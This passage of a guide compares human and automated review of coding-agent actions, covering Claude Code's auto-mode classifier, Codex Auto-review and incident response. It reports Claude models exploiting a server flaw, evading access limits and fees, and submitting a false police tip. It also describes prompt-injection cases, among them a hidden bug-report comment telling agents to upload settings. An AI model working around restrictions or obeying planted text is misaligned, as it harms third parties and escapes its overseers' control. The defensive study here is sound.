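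The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The 89 percent is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, since a reviewer that refused everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which put the figure at 93 percent in March 2026. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and neither figure is proof that users are careless.

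However, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of them probably just wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it does suggest that they read plans. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they had in mind. A permission prompt may show only one long shell command from the middle of a task.

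Research on older kinds of prompt found similar habits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that few people pay attention to permission screens when installing an app, and that people accept consent dialogs by habit when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Other studies found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears.

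Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than the rest to approve actions without close review (70 percent against 43 percent). The survey relies on self-reports, and heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

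Saved approvals are hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A user who picks "don't ask again" at the fortieth prompt may only want the prompts to stop.

### When people do better

People caught far more in two smaller studies, where harmful requests were common.

| Study | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
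|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a reviewer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has much less reason to keep reading than one who sees a bad request every few minutes.

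The second row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. A second group saw only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven that went beyond the task, and refused 53.9 percent of those seven. So reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful, at least in a session too short for much fatigue.

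A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. A "never" rule would have stopped those actions without another decision. Overall, this group stopped only about 40 percent of the bad actions.

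What the approval prompt shows also matters. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

In one study, 80 volunteers each saw one of four versions of the approval screen. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43.3 percent when the screen showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 percent when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. People approved 24.2 percent with a fourth version, which linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The difference between the third and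 fourth versions could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and fourth is large.

Better screens take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the fourth version. At that slower pace, 100 prompts would take almost an hour. Few users would spend that long on routine commands, but the extra time is worthwhile when approving one change to a customer database.

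### How auto mode works

Auto mode checks what the agent reads and what it does. A probe scans tool results, such as web pages and command output, before they enter the agent's context. If a passage looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning that the agent should treat the passage as suspect and return to the user's request.

The classifier then reviews actions before they run. Anthropic says it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. So even if a stranger's web page misleads the agent, the page's text doesn't reach the classifier. The agent also can't persuade the classifier to allow an action by claiming, for example, that the user implicitly approved it earlier.

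Anthropic found that adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Under this restriction, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier does receive the contents of CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file, so anyone who can alter that file may be able to influence the classifier as well as the agent.

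The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Agents can also pass work to other agents, so the classifier checks each task when the first agent hands it over. It checks then because the second agent's record shows the task as a user's request, which makes anything in it look authorised. When the second agent finishes, the classifier also reviews its actions in case it was hijacked by something it read.

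Edits to ordinary files in the project folder skip the classifier. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect them later through version control, but this helps only if the user checks the changes.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March 2026, based on harmless actions, overreaching actions and attempts to leak private data. The harmless actions came from its own employees' sessions. The overreaching actions were also real, and Anthropic picked them from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The attempts to leak data were artificial.

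| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (52) | Artificial leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent figure is the most informative because it comes from actions an agent really tried to take. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

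In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history.

### Why most blocks are false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and assume for illustration that five are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block 0.4 percent of the harmless actions (about 40 of 9,995) and 83 percent of the dangerous ones (about four of the five). About one in eleven of those roughly 44 blocks would stop a dangerous action. On average, slightly less than one dangerous action would get through.

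The answer depends heavily on the assumed number:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 (assumed) | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Share of blocks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 1 in 49 |
| 5 | 40 | 4 | 1 in 11 |
| 50 | 40 | 42 | About half |

A user who checks a few blocked actions and finds nothing wrong may start approving the rest without checking, as people do with permission prompts. But 44 decisions are far easier to consider carefully than thousands, and the agent can resolve many of them by finding another way to do the task.

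The same arithmetic shows why the classifier has a second stage. With the first stage alone, it would block about 850 harmless actions and catch, on average, only 0.5 more dangerous actions than with both stages.

### Changes since March

The March figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has given it more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic has also designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. For those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

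Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had worked, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had not shared. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Auto mode now caught about half of the unshared attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. These attacks were built to find weaknesses, so 7 percent is not comparable with the 17 percent from March.

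Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the tester study but is weaker evidence, because flagged sessions are not typical and users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

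### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI describes Codex's Auto-review as a separate agent that answers requests in the user's place, mainly requests to act outside the sandbox. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the review workload with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

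| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reads and edits in the project folder | Mainly requests to act outside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, tool calls and CLAUDE.md | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool results |
| After repeated refusals | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
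| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The two miss rates come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the products. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review refused 99.3 percent of artificial prompt injections in three main categories of attack, and 90.2 percent when the test also covered deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues add that many of the extra misses were not serious.

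Auto-review can check where a job name came from because it receives tool results and can look things up. That access also lets planted text reach the reviewer. OpenAI's testers in some cases misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the company warns users not to treat it as a guarantee.

### Limits the user never stated

The most critical test of these reviewers comes from outside the companies. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The requests were deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Under the test's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but it tried to delete a colleague's.

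The reviewers approved most of the actions that broke such limits: 13 of 24 in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. They also blocked between 10 and 37 percent of the permitted actions. The results on these requests don't clearly show that the reviewers could tell permitted actions from those that broke the limits.

This scoring is somewhat harsh on the reviewers, because for 132 of the 143 bad actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit. A human reviewer without inside knowledge would also have had to guess. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted owner, environment and component, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

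| Reviewer | Bad actions approved: original request | Bad actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ slightly from the first run because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none of them tried a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94 percent of tasks, up from 25 percent.

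Using a stronger reviewing model did not help the way adding the extra sentence did. Codex's reviewer approved 82 of the 84 bad actions with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 77 with the smaller Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to do much better than Sonnet 5 only because it declined to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Claude Code therefore blocked many harmless actions too.

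Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, then approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. In a separate comparison across several models, with explicit limits, reviewers missed 60 percent of forbidden job cancellations when they couldn't see tool results and 4 percent when they could. Withholding tool results protects auto mode's classifier from planted text, but it also makes violations like these harder to catch.

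Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user will forget some. The bad actions came from ordinary overreach, not from an attacker, so the test does not show how well such limits work against prompt injection.

### A division of labour

Software is better at reviewing routine actions because it doesn't tire and can check thousands of them. People have context the software lacks, such as whose files matter and what the company has promised its customers. They also seem to pay more attention when they have fewer and clearer decisions to make. The studies tested only parts of the following arrangement.

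| Step | Reviewer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Person | The limits in the request, and the agent's plan |
| Each action | Software | Whether the request authorises it, and what harm it could do |
| Blocked actions the agent can't work around | Person | Whether the user really wants this exact action |
| High-stakes steps | Person, with software | The exact target, and whether anyone can undo the change |
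| Finished work | Person | The changed files, and anything the agent did outside them |

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally reads files and proposes changes but can't edit the project until the user approves. This is a good time to state whose files the agent may change and which systems it must leave alone. Someone still has to check the agent's actions, because a plan can't account for hostile text that the agent reads later. For commands the agent should never run, a deny rule is safer than a limit stated in conversation, which can be lost in a long session. The rule blocks matching commands in every mode.

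Claude Code lists recently blocked actions under `/permissions`, where the user can approve one for another attempt. In Codex, `/approve` permits one retry of the exact blocked action, and Auto-review can still refuse it. Most blocks are false alarms, so approving a blocked action is often right, provided the user's request calls for it.

Once an agent has finished, the user's reading of the changed files may be the only review that ordinary edits get. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected these changes were also less likely to approve risky actions, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. But the changed files won't show that an agent sent an email or deleted something on a server. The reviewer needs the log of tool calls to see that, and only 20 percent of the developers reported logging or auditing agent actions.

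Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, even with auto mode on. It says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of these changes. A user can add an ask rule, which makes Claude Code prompt before a chosen command, such as one that pushes code, even in auto mode. Too many of these rules will make the prompts routine again. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

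An agent that runs unattended, such as one that sorts bug reports, has nobody to ask. When the classifier repeatedly blocks its actions, those actions don't run and the agent continues with the rest of its task. Its operator has to decide in advance which steps the agent may never take alone, and have it leave those as drafts for a person to approve.

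## What to do when an action looks wrong

A user who sees a warning sign usually can't tell yet what caused it. A stranger's text may have hijacked the agent, the agent may have misunderstood the request, or it may have gone further than the user wanted in order to finish the task. The first steps are the same in all three cases, so the user can take them without knowing the cause.

### One review for attacks, mistakes and overreach

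Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unwanted actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to avoid a limit in their page-fetching tool.

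Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. A script on the university's server gave out any file on request. Claude requested the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and used that flaw to run commands on the server. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

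Persistence doesn't require an attacker. A reviewer who checked the university case only for planted text might well have found none and closed the matter, even though the agent had run commands on someone else's server without permission.

The false police tip looks more like a mistake. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", though the site contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

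Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A reviewer who checked the tip only against those rules might have approved it. It also helps to ask whether the person who set the task would have wanted the action.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company investigated itself and does not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. Anthropic's account is therefore good evidence that such actions happen, but not evidence of how often they do.

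The cause still matters later, because it determines what to fix. The user needs to keep the hostile text away from the agent if the cause was an attack, or make the request clearer or narrow the agent's access if it was a mistake or overreach.

### The steps in order

1. Refuse the action and stop the whole session. An agent that receives only a refusal may look for another way to do the same thing. If a program it started may still be running, disconnect the computer from the network.
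2. Copy the transcript and logs to a place the agent can't write to. They may be the only record of what it read and did, and some records don't last. For example, Anthropic reclaims the virtual machine behind a Claude Code cloud session after a period of inactivity.
3. Write down which files, commands and websites the task required. Do this before reading the agent's explanation, which can make an unnecessary step seem natural.
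4. Find the last outside content the agent read before its behaviour changed, and view the raw text. This is the quickest way to test for an attack.
5. Establish what ran and what left the machine. The answer determines who else needs to know.
6. Cancel and replace every credential the agent could have read. Whoever has a stolen credential can use it until somebody cancels it.
7. Check for new login keys, scheduled jobs, packages, instruction files, saved memory and settings. Any of these could restart the problem.
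8. Report what happened to the agent's vendor and to the owner of the source. Other people's agents may be reading the same text.
9. Resume in a fresh session without the suspect content. The old session still has it in context.

If the log shows a credential leaving the machine, replace the credential immediately after stopping the agent and investigate afterwards, because someone may already be using it.

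### Finding the text that changed the agent's behaviour

The user checks the transcript against the written list from step 3 to find the first action that isn't on it, then works backwards to the last web page, file or message from outside. If an agent was editing a date function, then read a bug report, then opened a password file, the bug report is the first thing to examine.

The best version to check is the harness's saved copy, opened in a plain text editor.

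The cause may be something the agent read earlier, because a page from an hour before may still be in its context. If the most recent outside content looks harmless, the user should keep reading back to the start of the session, then check the instruction files and saved memory that the agent loaded before it began.

### Why the agent's own account is only a lead

An agent's explanation of its own action can be wrong, because the model writes it from the same context that led to the action. If that context includes a false maintenance notice, the agent may explain that it was doing maintenance. Asking can still save time. For instance, the agent may name the page where it found an instruction, which the user can then check in the transcript.

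Planted text can also affect what an agent leaves out, as in NVIDIA's test, where Codex's summary omitted the delay it had added.

An agent can also be wrong when no attacker has misled it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. If asked which systems it had attacked, Claude could have wrongly answered that they were simulated, because that is what it had been told. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions, so an agent's account of its actions can be unreliable even when the agent isn't hiding anything.

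Before asking the agent about the action, the user should save the transcript and switch off the agent's tools. The user should then check each claim in the agent's answer against a record that the agent did not write.

### What ran and what left the machine

The log of tool calls shows which commands the agent issued, but not everything those commands did, which is how the 0DIN attack stayed hidden. The user needs to read any script the agent ran and compare the log with other records, such as the sandbox's list of connections, the company's firewall log, or the login history of an online service.

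Each of these records has gaps. A proxy's log omits traffic from programs that bypass the proxy, and a list of websites may not include domain name lookups. If the evidence doesn't show whether a password left the machine, it is safer to assume that it did, because replacing a password usually does far less harm than leaving a stolen one in use.

### Replacing credentials

The list of credentials to replace should include everything the agent had access to, even if the log shows it opening only one file. A program the agent started could have read others without leaving a log entry. On an ordinary laptop, the exposed credentials can range from those in `.env` files to the browser's saved sessions.

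The agent's own login also belongs on the list. Anthropic says that on Linux, Claude Code stores keys and tokens in a file that only the user's account can open. The agent's commands normally run under that account, so the file's permissions won't stop them from reading it.

Limiting an agent's access beforehand makes replacing credentials after a suspicious action much quicker. In cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, the user's GitHub credential never enters the virtual machine, which holds only a short-lived credential for that session. The user would still have to replace any other passwords they had put in the machine.

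Deleting a password from a file doesn't cancel it. The user has to cancel it at the service that issued it and confirm that the old one no longer works. Some credentials need an extra step:

- For a website login, sign out of all devices as well as changing the password, because a stolen session cookie may otherwise keep working.
- For an SSH key, remove the old public key from every server that accepts it.
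- For a cloud login, look for access keys or accounts created since the incident began, because an attacker may have used the old login to make a new one.

It is best to do this from another computer, because if the agent installed malicious software, that software could also steal anything the user types on the affected machine. The new credentials should stay off that machine until the user has finished checking it.

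The service's own log can show whether anyone used the old credential after the agent could have read it and before it was cancelled. A login from an unfamiliar address would confirm that the credential leaked.

### Checking for leftover changes

Version control shows most changes to a project's files, including new packages and edited instruction files. It doesn't show changes to ignored files or to anything outside the project folder, such as the Codex settings that the Downloads attack altered.

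The user therefore also needs to check the account's list of accepted login keys, its scheduled jobs and startup files, and the agent's allow rules, hooks, MCP servers and saved memory. File modification times can narrow the search, though a program can alter them. Online accounts need checking too, because an agent with access to email could have added a forwarding rule, and one with access to GitHub could have added a collaborator.

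These checks work well when the transcript accounts for everything the agent ran. They can't prove that a computer is clean after unknown code has run with the user's full access, because that code could have hidden its changes. In that case, the user should discard the virtual machine, if the agent ran in one, or reinstall the operating system from a trusted source. Recovery is much quicker for someone who was running the agent in a disposable environment.

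### Reporting and restarting

Claude Code users can report suspicious behaviour to Anthropic with the `/feedback` command. A useful report includes the time, the model, the user's request, the unexpected action and the text that seems to have caused it. Transcripts can contain passwords, so the user should replace any exposed credentials and remove private data before sending a transcript.

The owner of the website or repository needs to know where the hostile text is. A private message is safer than a public issue, because other agents could read the text if it were pasted into an issue. If the agent sent something to a third party, that party also needs to know.

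To restart, the user should write a new request instead of resuming the old conversation or pasting in its summary, since both can contain the attacker's text. The new request can include any limit the first one lacked.

### An invented incident

Suppose a developer named Priya maintains the billing software at a small company. Her coding agent runs on her laptop. Its commands run in a sandbox that can connect only to the company's package source, but the agent can open web pages with a separate tool. At 14:02, she asks it to fix the wrong dates on some invoices. The agent traces the fault to an open-source date library and opens a bug report in the library's public issue tracker.

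| Time | What Priya sees or does | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14:09 | The agent asks to retry a blocked upload outside the sandbox, to an address she doesn't know | Refuse and end the session, because fixing a date requires no upload |
| 14:12 | She copies the transcript and the sandbox's connection log to another drive | Save them before anything overwrites them |
| 14:15 | She writes that the task needed the date code, its tests and the library's documentation | Investigate, because the upload is not on the list |
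| 14:22 | The transcript shows that the agent opened the bug report at 14:06, read `.env` at 14:07 and tried the upload at 14:08 | Examine the bug report, the last outside content before the change |
| 14:27 | The raw text has a hidden comment telling agents to send their settings as "diagnostics" | Treat it as an attack and call Tom, the company's contact for incidents |
| 14:35 | The log shows one refused upload, and the web tool opened only the bug report | Assume the credentials are exposed anyway, because the log omits domain name lookups |
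| 14:40 | From Tom's computer, they start replacing the database password and every other credential the agent could have read | Cancel each old one at the service that issued it |
| 15:40 | The services' logs show no unfamiliar logins and no new keys | Keep the billing system running, because there is no sign of misuse |
| 15:50 | The agent's saved memory has a new note to upload diagnostics after every fix | Keep a copy and delete the note, which the next session would have loaded |
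| 16:10 | She writes privately to the library's maintainers and reports the case to the agent's vendor | Give them the location of the hidden comment so that they can act on it |
| 16:25 | She starts a fresh session with the web tool off and a test password in `.env` | Describe the bug in her own words, so the agent doesn't need the report |

The agent could work again two hours and 16 minutes after the first signal, and replacing credentials took nearly half of that time. If Priya had kept only test passwords on her laptop and blocked the agent from reading her other logins, she could have skipped most of that work. If she had restarted at 14:30 without checking the saved memory, the new session could have tried the same upload.

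### When the cause is harmless

Suppose instead that the bug report's raw text contains nothing unusual. The transcript shows that the upload came from the project's own test script, which loads `.env` and sends a crash report when a test fails. The project's history shows that a colleague added this feature three weeks earlier, and the colleague confirms it. The upload address matches the one in the company's account with an error-reporting service.

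Priya can close the investigation at 14:45. The script loaded the passwords without printing them, and the sandbox blocked the report, so she has no credentials to replace. She checks that crash reports leave out the passwords, then adds that one address to the sandbox's list of permitted addresses, notes the explanation for her colleagues and starts a fresh session. The false alarm has taken 36 minutes.

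Priya can call the upload harmless because the project's history and the company's account both explain it. The absence of planted text would not have been enough to show that. If the agent had written the upload command itself for no clear reason, she would still have had to replace the credentials, and her next request should have told the agent not to upload anything.

### Why the false tip took so long to find

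Claude submitted the tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine or ten days after that. Bot Mutiny notes that press reports say this was on 7 October, while Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. According to Rijo, most of the cases in the October report came from a transcript review that began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as the earlier break-ins, which was unlikely to turn up a false tip, and only later looked for less serious actions on real websites.

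The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This limited the harm, but Anthropic could not have counted on it happening.

Anthropic says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. An organisation can send a first notice before it finishes its review and explain later, since the recipient needs only the submission's time, page and text to find it and set it aside.

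Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, according to a New York Times report cited in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). None were processed. After Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

### Logs, failed calls and a named person

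An organisation can investigate only what it has recorded. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. With only the tool calls, a reviewer may see that an agent opened a password file but not the sentence in its input that led it to do so. These logs can contain passwords and private messages, so few people should be able to read them. The agent should not be able to change them.

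Anthropic's search for break-ins shows why old logs are worth keeping. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident there, from January. An organisation that deleted its logs after three months could not have found it. Keeping a list of every agent that can reach the internet would also help ensure that a search covers all of them.

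Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A small company can do something similar by searching its logs for addresses outside its permitted list and having a person read the matches.

Failed calls can be an early sign of an attack, so some deserve their own alert. It makes sense to choose failures that the task is unlikely to explain, such as a refused connection to an unknown address or a blocked attempt to read a key folder. Agents also cause many ordinary errors, such as mistyped file names, and people would soon ignore the alerts if every error triggered one. David C says the people running a system should know what its normal behaviour looks like. That knowledge also helps them choose these alerts.

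An organisation that uses AI agents needs someone to receive alerts about their actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Everyone who uses an agent should know the name of the person to tell, and that person needs the authority to stop agents and cancel credentials without waiting for approval. Agents also run at night and at weekends, so a deputy needs the same authority when that person is away.
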